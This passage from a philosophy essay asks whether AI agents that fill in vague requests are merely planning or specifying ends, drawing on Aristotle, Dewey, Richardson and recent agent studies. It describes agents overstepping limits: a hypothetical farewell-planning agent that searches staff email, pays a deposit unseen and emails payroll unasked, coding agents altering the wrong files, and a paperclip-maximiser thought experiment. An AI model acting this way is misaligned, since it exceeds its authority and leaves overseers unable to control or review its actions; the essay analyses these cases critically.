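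It is unclear whether revising the problem led to better designs. Dorst and Cross had no comparison group that had to stick to the original brief, and the teachers judged only nine designs. Kruger and Cross sorted nine designers working on a single task by whether they concentrated on the problem, the solution, the information provided or their prior knowledge. They found no straightforward relation between these strategies and the overall quality of the solutions.

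### How people reason and whether they reason well

These studies are evidence against the view that people come to a choice with fixed weights and apply them. They do not show whether people are right to choose differently, and Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak say that their findings do not challenge theories of how people *should* decide. A person could use such a theory to check how far her preferences had drifted while she was choosing.

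Suppose a student cared little about commuting until she read the offers, and now gives it a lot of weight. She may have pictured 40 minutes on a bus twice a day and understood for the first time what it would be like, or she may have been leaning towards Splendor and needed the commute to matter. Her ratings would be the same in either case. The shift might have practical advantages, since the people in Lee and Holyoak's experiment decided faster and more confidently when the gap between the snacks had widened more. But fast, confident choices can still be bad. Simon and colleagues suggest that an inflated preference may help explain why people overpay for things they end up not using.

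To judge whether the student reasoned well, we would need to know why she changed her weights and have a view about what makes such a change good. An instrumentalist would ask whether she had learned something about buses that bears on what she already wanted. Richardson would ask whether her new view fits her other ends and her firm judgments. Neither would give much weight to a view she no longer held 15 minutes later. Defenders of specification should therefore not treat the job experiments as evidence that people reason well about their ends. At most, the experiments show that people's evaluations are unsettled enough for such reasoning to shape them.

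They do not prove the instrumentalist right either. She can say that the students' stable preferences were their real ones and that the shifts were noise. But the stable preferences were sometimes too weak to decide between the jobs, and in those cases, without the shift, the students would have had to pick.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Redescription is hardest when someone takes up an activity she knows nothing about. She may have to learn from experience what is worth doing, as the couple might on a wet Saturday in the hills. Millgram calls this practical induction. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of a man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness. Each was worth drinking, so he concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. He generalises from instances, like someone who sees many white swans and concludes that swans are white, but his conclusion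 is about what to pursue.

Buckareff also gives the instrumentalist's reply, which is that the man already wanted a beer he would enjoy, and used theoretical reasoning to predict that he will enjoy the next pint. Millgram accepts that this sometimes happens. But anyone who says it always happens has to find an existing desire to match each prediction, and he thinks a person in unfamiliar territory will often have none. Migrating birds could do well enough with a desire to fly south that came on every winter, he argues, but nature could not have equipped a chemist in advance with the aims she will need when she becomes a factory manager.

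Buckareff is not sure that this answers the objection. An instrumentalist could credit the chemist with a desire general enough to apply in any situation. This is a good answer if the desire is for enjoyment, because she can find out whether she enjoys running a factory without changing what she is looking for. But suppose she finds the work exhausting, and discovers that she cares a great deal about whether an anxious apprentice learns to use the lathe. The instrumentalist may say that she always wanted to do something worthwhile. But that desire did not favour helping apprentices over improving the accounts until experience taught her which was worthwhile, so it cannot replace what she learned.

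Callard calls it aspiration when people set out to acquire a value that they cannot yet fully appreciate. For example, a student who finds symphonies dull might enrol in a music class because she hopes to come to love them. Fehige's test is whether she would be pleased if she fully represented this love of music to herself. But she cannot yet represent it fully, which is why she is taking the class. If she may imagine listening as someone who already loves music, the test gives her the desire that she is still trying to acquire.

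An instrumentalist may answer that the student wants to become a music lover and that the class is a means to that end. Callard replies that the student expects her reasons to improve. She may now be attending partly to please a friend, but she knows that this is not what makes music worth loving. If she wanted only to please the friend, she could stop once she had learned to sound enthusiastic. Schmidtz's Kate could choose surgery just to settle on a career, whereas this student is already trying to respond to something in the music.

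Aspiration gives some people a reason to pursue an end that none of their present desires fully explains, but it does not guarantee that the end is good. Someone who joins a cult may also expect to understand its value later, and after a few years of daily chanting he may think he does. Unless he can say what he has learned in terms that do not depend on the chanting, it is hard to tell whether the experience taught him something or only changed him.

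### Does some end have to stay fixed?

Whether people find their ends or decide on them, they have to reason from something. The regress argument concludes from this that there must be an end about which they do not deliberate. That is ambiguous between two claims. If *d* stands for a deliberation, *x* for an end, and F(*x*, *d*) means that *x* stays fixed throughout *d*, they are:

∀d ∃x F(x, d): every deliberation has some end that stays fixed in it

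∃x ∀d F(x, d): some end stays fixed in every deliberation

In *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe criticized Aristotle because he seemed to her to move from the claim that every chain of reasons stops somewhere to the claim that there is one place where they all stop. The second claim does not follow from the first. In the same way, if every night one of two parents gets up for the baby, it need not be the same parent each time.

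Suppose a woman is offered a promotion that would involve late meetings. She takes it for granted that her evenings belong to her children, so she turns the promotion down. A year later, her teenagers spend their evenings in their rooms, and she asks whether she still has to be at home for them. This time she takes it for granted that she wants to do demanding work. Later still, after an illness, she may ask whether demanding work is worth the sacrifice, and take her family for granted again as an end. She can finish each deliberation by holding one end fixed, even though that end is open to question at another time.

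This removes the worry that she would never finish, but a defender of the regress argument can still object that if she has judged her work by her family, and her family by her work, perhaps nothing supports either. Richardson would point to her firm judgments about particular cases, such as her certainty that she was right to miss a meeting when her son broke his arm. Someone unsatisfied with this reply can insist that justification must begin with ends that need no support. But there could be several such ends, with some reasons resting on one and some on another, so it still would not follow that a single end stays fixed in every deliberation.

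She need not be holding one end fixed throughout, even if she always tries to make her ends fit together or to do whatever is best. These can be standards she follows in reasoning without being ends she reasons from. A waiter adding up a bill follows the rules of arithmetic, but those rules are not among the items he adds. The aim of doing whatever is best also gives her no starting point until she has some idea of which things are better than others. If she needs other ends and judgments to form that idea, she is reasoning from those.

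Aristotle can hold that happiness is a fixed end without relying on the regress argument, on the ground that all people want to be happy because they are human. This claim about human nature could be true even if a creature with a different nature could deliberate about all of its ends in turn. It also leaves more open to deliberation than it seems to. Even on Cammack's strict reading, the woman could ask how much time to give her friends, and on Wiggins's she could also ask whether friendship belongs in a happy life.

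Dewey would agree that the woman has to rely on something each time, since she cannot think about the promotion while doubting everything she cares about. But he would treat whatever she relies on as settled only for now. Richardson would too, even if it were her ultimate end. Aristotle, Dewey and Richardson can all accept that she holds something fixed in this decision. They disagree about whether there is anything she could never reconsider on another occasion.

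If there is not, she could end up a long way from where she started, by steps that each seemed reasonable. Suppose, on a smaller scale, that the colleague plans a dinner for Maria, then invites the whole office so that nobody feels left out. Because many of them have children to collect, she moves it to a weekday lunchtime. She adds a short training session so that another department will pay for the sandwiches, and postpones the event by two weeks because the trainer is on holiday. By then Maria has left. At each step the colleague had a reason for the change and kept nearly everything else as it was. If this had been her own party, she might say she had found something she liked better, but the manager had asked her for a farewell.

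## What AI agents are told to do and what they fill in

The colleague ended up with a training lunch partly because nobody had written down what would count as a good farewell. For a long time, AI researchers avoided this difficulty by giving their programs an explicit test for success. "Planning" in this older sense means finding a series of actions that leads from a known situation to one that passes the test.

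### Working back from a test

A classical planner is a program that receives a description of the starting state, a list of possible actions, and a test for success, which is usually a list of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the program can use it, and effects, which are true afterwards. Suppose someone wants such a program to book a restaurant. In the starting state the manager is in the office, and the test is that there is a confirmed booking. The program has three actions:

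| Action | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager to sign the expenses form | The manager in the office | A signed form |
| Collect the company card | A signed form | The card |
| Pay the deposit | The card | A confirmed booking |

The planner works backwards from the test. Only paying the deposit produces a booking, and paying requires the card, so getting the card becomes a subgoal. The only way to get the card is to collect it from the finance office, which requires a signed form, so getting the form signed becomes a second subgoal. The manager can sign the form at once, so the search ends there. The planner then reverses the order of its search and gets the form signed, collects the card and pays the deposit.

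Aristotle's geometer worked backwards in much the same way. Many planners search forwards from the starting state, but they apply the same test. Either way, the subgoals depend only on the test and the list of actions. If someone added an action for booking by telephone without a deposit, the planner could do without the card and the form.

The planner also has nothing to interpret. If the test requires only a confirmed booking, a table for two next February passes. This may annoy the person who wrote the test, but she didn't specify the date or the number of guests, so the planner did what it was supposed to do. This is a clear case of mere planning because the test settles the end.

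### Plans with gaps in them

Planners of this kind usually finished a plan before carrying out any of it, on the assumption that the starting state would not change in the meantime. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that the longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is that something has changed. They designed an agent that saves time by committing to plans and then thinking mostly about how to complete them.

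The agent's intentions are partial plans. In one example, an agent decides to pick up a book at the bookshop, but leaves open which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. It has to fill in these details before it needs them. In the meantime, the plan limits what else the agent considers, because a filter discards options that conflict with what it already intends. If the agent intends to spend all its cash at lunch, it cannot also intend to pay cash for the book, but it can still intend to buy the book, since it could use a card. Another process then weighs the remaining options against one another and forms new intentions.

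An agent that never reconsidered a plan would do badly when something unexpected happened, so the designers added a way to override the filter. Suppose an agent with this override has booked Maria's dinner for Friday, and the restaurant offers a discount for Thursday. The filter discards the offer because it conflicts with the plan, but an override condition might be that the guest of honour is busy. If the agent learns that Maria's daughter is graduating on Friday evening, it will weigh Thursday against Friday. With too many such conditions, the agent would keep reopening its plans, and with too few, it might hold the dinner without Maria. One of the possible outcomes Bratman and colleagues list is that the agent ignores an option it would have chosen if it had considered it.

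In the bookshop example, filling in the plan looks like a search for means, because anyone can tell whether the agent got the book. A plan to give Maria a good farewell is also partial, but choosing a route or a credit card would not complete it.

Computer scientists who teach this kind of design also use "deliberation" differently from Aristotle, who used it only for deciding how to achieve an end. In their lecture slides on practical reasoning, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) use it for deciding what state of affairs to achieve, and call deciding how to achieve it "means-ends reasoning".

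### An objective to maximise

Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that AI researchers have worked within what he calls the standard model since the field began. They design a system to optimise a fixed, known objective. One simple objective is a planner's test, which an outcome either passes or fails. Other objectives give each outcome a score, and when outcomes are uncertain, the system can rank its options by expected utility.

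This works well when the objective is easy to state. The rules of chess define winning, so the designer of a chess program doesn't have to. Outside such artificial settings, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, there is "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly". If the manager told a capable system to maximise the number of people at Maria's farewell, it might do best by advertising free food to the whole street.

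Russell proposes that engineers build machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Such a machine could have a reason to check with people before acting, whereas a machine with a fixed objective would have one only if checking helped it score higher.

### The farewell request in ordinary words

Many recent AI agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and then trained further to follow instructions. A second program, the harness, gives the model the user's request and the results of earlier steps, and carries out the commands the model produces, such as searching a directory or sending an email. A programmer may give such an agent software tests to pass, which makes its task more like a classical planner's. But often the agent receives only a few sentences of ordinary language and has to act on its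 interpretation of them.

Suppose the manager types "organise a good farewell for Maria, who is leaving after twenty years, for at most £600". The agent can use the staff directory, the company's calendars and email, and a payment card. It might proceed like this:

| What the agent does | What the request settles | What the agent fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Finds Maria in the directory | She has worked there for twenty years | Nothing, if only one Maria has |
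| Chooses a dinner | The farewell should be a good one | A dinner is better than a gathering or a book of letters |
| Invites the twelve people who email Maria most | Nothing | These people matter most to her, and it may search their email |
| Chooses Friday evening and tells Maria | It should be around the time she leaves | The exact day, and that it should not be a surprise |
| Finds a restaurant at £45 a head | Twelve people can cost at most £50 each | Which restaurant, and that the last £60 can stay unspent |
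| Pays the deposit | The farewell may cost up to £600 | It may commit the money before the manager sees the plan |

Some of these choices, such as the restaurant, concern causal means. Others, such as holding a dinner and whom to invite, help determine what the farewell will be. Still others concern what the agent has permission to do, and the manager may never learn about them. A summary that reads "dinner for twelve, Friday, £540" would look complete, but the manager couldn't tell from it that the agent had searched people's email, or that it had left out the caretaker because he doesn't use email.

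To give a classical planner the same job, someone would first have to write a test for success, such as "these twelve people have places at a restaurant on Friday for at most £600", which means choosing the dinner and the guests before the planner starts. The language model can start without those choices, and the manager can send the request without noticing that it leaves them open.

### How often models guess what nobody told them

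Leaving things out is harmless if the model fills them in as the user would have wanted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how often this happens. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. A travel adviser, for example, might have to warn people about the weather. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people judged it important. Each prompt gave the model ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the models also met the other ten.

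In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that applied only in certain circumstances, like the weather warning. A model may start with a summary because it usually does, without having worked out anything about the user. So its success with format is weak evidence that it would guess well about Maria.

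The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt included, the models' success with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as their success with stated ones. Updating a model could also change what it did by default. When nobody had asked for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Across all the updates in the study, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A company's travel adviser could therefore stop doing something customers relied on, even if the company hadn't changed its instructions.

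Writing everything down didn't solve the problem. When a prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow long instructions better. But a manager listing everything that matters about a farewell would also have to think of it all first, and she might overlook the caretaker.

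An irrelevant detail sometimes affects what a model presents as the answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) reports studies of how models handle financial questions that leave out something important. Swapping the data columns changed which plan the model put first in 61 of 84 pairs. The most careful current models had stopped making most of the other mistakes, but column order still affected their answers. Models also filled in whatever the context left open with their defaults. In one comparison, a failing agent looked up a missing fact in ten of ten runs when its instructions required the fact, but in one of ten when they only mentioned it.

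### When the agent acts on its guess

A wrong guess about what someone wants in a summary wastes a minute of the reader's time, but an agent that can delete files or spend money may do something irreversible. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old versions of a program or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request, ranging from fully explicit to so vague that "the old one" might refer to several things. They kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same across versions, so only the wording could explain a change in what an agent did.

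The five combinations of agent and model changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time. (Ji and colleagues describe these figures in one place as shares of all runs and in another as shares of the runs in which the agent acted.) Agents chose the wrong object more often when the request didn't identify it clearly. They were almost as willing to act when a mistake would affect a shared system as when it would affect only a test system. The researchers had turned off the usual requests for confirmation, so these figures don't show how often an agent would cause damage with a person watching.

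It also matters what the agent can find out. In an experiment by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations are in that name. The researchers changed how much the search revealed about the second one. They ran 16 tasks like this on 36 earlier agents, and some of them on three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

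| What the search returns | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they could see, even though the count showed another. The newest models always opened the second reservation and then cancelled neither. But when the search gave no sign of a second reservation, they almost always cancelled the one they could see. Zhao and colleagues show that no agent could do better in that last case. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two reservations, it will act equally often in both cases until it asks the user. An agent could avoid the mistake by always asking, but it would also ask when there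 was only one reservation.

Something similar happened when the researchers told the earlier agents not to go beyond what the user's words authorised. When two reservations matched, the agents then acted on one only 9% of the time, instead of 54%. But most of them also became less willing to act when only one reservation matched. The instruction had made them more cautious in general, but not necessarily better at recognising unclear requests.

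Sophia Silva's reservation is easier to check than Maria's farewell. There is a correct reservation, and the user can say which it is. A search of the company's records might reveal that Maria had kept all her old cards, but it would not show that the dinner was the correct farewell.

### Missing goals and missing restrictions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of leaving out different kinds of information. They took 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting file permissions, and ran five models in each of four harnesses. They checked separately whether the agent had finished the intended task and whether it had kept to their restrictions. In one scheduling task, they removed a sentence that prohibited access to certain material but still counted such access as a violation.

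| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The low scores do not by themselves show that the agents reasoned badly. An agent that was not told the goal still had to produce the result the researchers had in mind, so sensible work could count as a failure. An agent also could not reliably keep to restrictions that nobody had told it about. The last row is still worrying for users, because the agents finished the work as often as they did with full instructions. Someone who looked only at the finished work would have had little reason to suspect a problem. In the farewell example, everyone might enjoy the dinner without knowing about the email search.

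### How often agents ask and what it gains

The agent could avoid many of these mistakes by asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software faults from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-4o shortened the reports so that they left out important details, and also played a user who had the full version. Without explicit encouragement, the agents almost never asked anything. When told that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that questions were critical to success. Llama 3.1 had the opposite problem, and under that stronger instruction it asked questions about 93% of the reports that were already complete.

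When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, performance on the shortened reports improved by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. It tended to explore the code first and then ask about what it could not find, so it needed about four questions per report, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder. However, the agents were poor at telling when they needed to ask.

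How often an agent asks for missing details depends on both the model and the kind of task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from 188 tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs on tasks that required various online tools and in 81% on programming tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% and 11%. The benefit of asking also varied. On the tool tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions without asking, and on 78% when it could ask. With full instructions, the figure was 100%. *LHAW* deliberately included many tasks on which agents had failed after details were removed, so in everyday requests missing details might do less harm and asking might help less.

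The experimental set-up also affects how often an agent asks. On incomplete office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used some of the same tasks and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through, so an agent organising a farewell might already have paid the deposit before it asked anything.

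Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user doesn't want many. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was ready to answer questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs in the first condition and 124 in the second. It also completed less of the work in the second, though each question helped more. A manager who says she is busy may get fewer unnecessary questions, but she leaves more for the agent to fill in.

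How often agents ask questions also depends on the harness. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. Nobody answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of answers by assuming that the agent would then have done as well as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, which the agents seldom asked about.

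Asking for permission is also different from asking what someone wants. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Many of those requests are presumably harmless. But a manager who clicks "approve" when the agent asks to pay a deposit may not have considered whether the farewell should be a dinner.

In the experiments where agents received answers, the simulated user had the complete instructions, so a good question could recover a detail the researchers had removed. Pu and colleagues say they did not study requests with several valid interpretations. The manager who wanted a good farewell may have no more detailed instructions in mind, so her answer could depend on which option the agent mentions first and whether it tells her that the dinner would leave out forty-eight people.

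## Is an AI agent's choice of subgoals mere planning?

The manager's request leaves room for a dinner, a gathering or a book of letters, and the agent books a dinner. If she has no detailed wishes about the farewell, the agent cannot be carrying them out, so anyone who calls its work mere planning has to explain what ruled out the gathering and the book of letters.

### A dinner, a deposit and an email to payroll

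Suppose the agent decides that the farewell will be a dinner for twelve. While looking through staff records for the people closest to Maria, it finds that the caretaker earns less than other caretakers, and it emails the payroll office to ask for a correction. Later, it pays the restaurant's deposit.

When the agent pays the deposit, it is only taking a step towards an end that is already settled. When it decides on the dinner, it specifies the manager's vague end. When it emails payroll, it adopts an end that nobody gave it. A log might list all three as subgoals, but we can separate them with two tests. The first is whether achieving the subgoal would be at least part of achieving what the manager asked for. Holding a good farewell dinner would be, but paying a deposit would not. The second is whether any reason for the subgoal would remain if the manager cancelled the farewell. The dinner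 and the deposit would then be pointless, but the agent would still have a reason to email payroll, because the caretaker would still be underpaid.

The answers can be mixed, since the agent may choose Friday evening partly because the restaurant has a table then and partly because it treats a long evening as a better farewell than a lunch. An adopted end may also be a good one. The designer who took on the train's toilets also went beyond his brief. The manager may be glad to hear about the caretaker, but also alarmed that an agent she asked to organise a farewell has been writing to payroll.

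The views in the earlier sections would classify the three choices roughly as follows:

| | Paying the deposit | Deciding on the dinner | Emailing payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Aristotelian | Choosing a means | Choosing the best of several means | Leaving an assistant's work for something else |
| Instrumentalist | Planning | Planning as far as the manager's wishes go, then picking | Serving some other desire, if anyone has it |
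| Dewey | Planning that may turn up a reason to revise the end | Working out what the end is | Acting on a discovery the manager should hear about |
| Specificationist | Choosing a causal means | Specifying the end | Adopting a new end |

All four agree that the deposit is a means and that the request for a farewell does not justify the email. The Aristotelian can say that an assistant does not deliberate about whether to assist, just as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, so an agent that starts correcting salaries is no longer acting as an assistant. The instrumentalist will look for a desire that the email serves, and may find one in the manager if she cares about fair pay. Richardson's conditions rule the email out as a specification, because paying the caretaker properly is not a way of saying goodbye to Maria.

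The four positions disagree about the dinner less than their vocabulary suggests. If the manager's wishes favoured a dinner, an instrumentalist can say that the agent found this out and planned accordingly. If her wishes favoured none of the options, the instrumentalist says that the agent just picked one. But in that case the manager's end justifies holding some farewell, not choosing a dinner over a gathering, so choosing the dinner was more than mere planning. The literal Aristotelian calls the dinner a means, but thinks that choosing the best means takes good judgment about what a farewell is for, and that people can be blamed for judging badly. So none of the four has good grounds for calling the choice mere planning unless the manager had in effect already made it. They still disagree about whether the agent could have chosen well or badly if the manager's wishes favoured no option.

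### "It has no ends of its own"

Many people will object that an AI agent wants nothing. Fehige's thermostat has no ends because it feels nothing, and perhaps a language model is only a more elaborate thermostat. If it has no ends, they will argue, it can only work out how to achieve other people's, and that is planning.

The objection draws on a real difference between two uses of the word "autonomy", which Totschnig (2020) describes in *Fully Autonomous AI*. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can choose the right action by itself in situations that nobody prepared it for. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, even though a passenger chooses the destination. Philosophers who follow Kant call an agent autonomous if it decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be, as a woman does when she decides to devote herself to pursuing knowledge. Someone who thinks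 that AI agents only plan can say that they are autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

Totschnig thinks the two are harder to separate than this suggests, because a goal always has to be interpreted. He takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an immensely capable AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. Steve Petersen, another philosopher, had asked whether something still counts as a paper clip if there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If it does not, the AI has a reason to stop. Its designers might try to avoid the question by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects they want. But Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on other terms and on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If those theories turned out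 to be confused, the AI would be in the same position as we would be if we were given a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. We could ask what whoever set the goal meant, or what they would have meant if they had known what we know, and we might get different answers.

He concludes that when an agent reinterprets its goal in this way, it is for all practical purposes deciding for itself what its goal will be, and so is autonomous in the philosophers' sense. The first half of this is right, and it applies more easily to Maria's farewell than to paper clips. How far a superhuman machine's picture of the world would drift from ours is, as Totschnig admits, a matter for speculation, but "a good farewell" is vague on the day the manager types it. (He also thought that existing systems could keep their goals fixed because they knew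 about only one domain. That was fair to self-driving cars in 2020, but people now give agents requests about almost anything.)

The second half goes too far, because interpreting an end someone else has given you is different from giving yourself one. Totschnig himself mentions the long debate about how to interpret political constitutions. A judge who interprets a constitution settles questions its authors left open, but she is answerable to what they wrote, and she can get it wrong in a way they could not. If interpretation were already full autonomy, there would be no difference between deciding on the dinner and emailing payroll.

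### Deciding on somebody else's behalf

The objection is that the agent has no ends of its own, so everything it does, if it works properly, serves the manager's ends, and therefore those ends determine what it does. The last step does not follow, because the manager's ends may be too vague to determine what the agent does.

We can see this by replacing the agent with a person. Suppose the manager is away and leaves the farewell to a temp who has never met Maria and does not care about her. The temp books the dinner for twelve, and the manager returns to find that forty-eight people were not invited. The manager did not decide this. The temp's own ends did not determine it either, since she wanted only her wages and would have earned the same by organising the gathering. Yet she settled something for the manager. If a human assistant can do this when her own ends have no bearing on the choice,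 then an AI agent's lack of ends is no reason to think that it cannot.

The manager gave the temp the authority to decide on the farewell, which is different from deciding on it herself. That difference is why people choose their solicitors carefully. Someone might reply that she did decide, because her end was "whatever the temp thinks best" and the temp fulfilled it. But that end would have fitted the gathering and the book equally well. Like the woman's supposed desire to do whatever seemed best at the time, it is compatible with any choice and so explains none.

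A coin toss is a more troublesome comparison, because the manager could have used one to settle on the dinner without specifying anything. So the fact that the agent settled on something does not show that it reasoned about what a good farewell is. To find out whether it did, we would need to know what its choice depended on. If it would have chosen differently on learning that Maria likes a crowd, or how close she is to the caretaker, then its choice depended on considerations that bear on whether the farewell would be good. We can then criticise the choice by those considerations, as we would a person's, without first deciding whether the agent feels anything. If the choice depended only on the order of the options, the comparison with a coin toss is fair.

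Aristotle might still refuse to call this deliberation. In Book 3 of the *Ethics* he says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and he thinks choice begins from a wish for something good. If an AI has no wishes, it cannot choose in his sense. But then it cannot choose the restaurant either, so his view does not support the claim that the AI plans without specifying.

One could also argue that a person must care about things herself to specify an end *well*. The colleague could imagine being left out of the dinner, so she knew that a slice of cake might not feel like having said goodbye. An AI agent has to rely on what people have written about such things. This may make it a worse judge of farewells, and the experiments with unstated requirements give some reason to expect mistakes. But in making those mistakes, the agent would still be judging what the manager's end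 requires.

### Judging an end and committing to it

The objection is partly right, and Kantian work on ends can help to explain how. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Reath, writing about people rather than AI, asks what reason contributes when a person takes up an end that morality does not require, such as a trip down the Amazon, learning to bake bread, or having children. A Humean would leave such ends to desire. Rational intuitionists hold that some ends are worth choosing whatever anyone desires, and that reason has to recognise which. Reath develops a Kantian alternative on which reason imposes a procedure for choosing ends but supplies no list of good ones. A person should look critically at the merits of the end, be able to state her reasons for it, reach a judgment that stays stable over time, and check it against other people's judgments. On his view, following such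 a procedure makes the judgment correct, rather than just reliably detecting a value that was already there.

Reath calls this the evaluative moment of setting an end and distinguishes it from the moment of commitment. A woman may judge that the Amazon trip would be well worth taking without committing herself to it. Once she commits, she has a new reason to look for flights, which lasts until she gives up the trip.

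An agent can do much of the evaluating. It can list the reasons for the dinner and for the gathering, and ask two of Maria's colleagues what they think. A model that ranks the options differently when someone swaps the columns of a table fails the requirement of stability, but this fault is fixable in principle. But the reason to hold a farewell depends on the manager's commitment, not the agent's. She can call off the farewell, and the agent should then stop. So even when the agent specifies the end, it does not set an end for itself in Reath's sense, and to this extent the objection is correct.

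Delegation thus lets one party evaluate an end and another commit to it. It works best if the manager sees the plan for the dinner before the agent pays the deposit, because she can then judge what she is committing herself to. Otherwise, she is committed to a dinner that only the agent has evaluated.

### Whether a very intelligent system would question its goals

So far the agent has taken for granted that the farewell is worth holding. Whether an AI could reason its way to a different final goal is a separate question, which philosophers have mostly discussed for machines far more capable than people. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. People who fear that AI could destroy humanity often rely on this thesis, since it implies that a brilliant machine could have making paper clips as its only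 final goal.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) argues that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. One is instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching a given goal and can go with any goal. But the machines in the frightening stories do more than this. A chess computer that seizes the electricity supply to keep winning has considered what besides its moves on the board affects its success. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether winning at chess is important. People do consider this, as when an adult playing a small child realises that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win.

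They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The comparison proves less than they want, because a general who gives up a battle is still serving the war she was given. She is a better example of someone who specifies an end. If her government tells her to secure the border, she has to decide what a secure border would be, and she may settle this for the whole country without questioning the war.

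The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the instrumental view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but expects it to change that goal rarely, if ever. It would need a standard for comparing its goal with another, and the only one it has is the goal it is reflecting on. If a machine whose goal is to make paper clips were asked whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would work out which goal would lead to more paper clips. Häggström makes an exception for cases where changing the goal serves the original goal. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it comes across, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if the machine makes ecosystem preservation its final goal. The machine would accept,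 and so adopt a new final goal for the sake of the old one, much as Schmidtz's Kate took up surgery in order to settle on a career.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paper clips. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paper clips, but something like making paper clips until a worthier goal came along. Instrumentalists redescribe the politician who came to care about the homeless in the same way, and both redescriptions need evidence from before the change. We could look for that evidence in a classical planner's program, where somebody has written down the goal. Nobody has written down a language model's final goal, if it has one, so the redescription is as hard to test for a language model as it is for a person.

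Totschnig's second argument, which he considers incontrovertible, is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would not pursue a goal just because someone had given it one. It would know that anyone has reason to pursue a goal only because of some value the goal serves. But a mercenary may understand that nothing justifies his war and fight in it anyway. Totschnig needs to show that a machine that understood this point about goals would also be motivated by it, and a Humean will deny that understanding alone motivates anyone.

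We can classify the choice of the dinner without settling this dispute. Even a machine that could never give up its final goal might have to decide what achieving it would involve. Häggström's machine never evaluates whether paper clips are worth making, but it would still have to determine what counts as a paper clip, which is Petersen's question.

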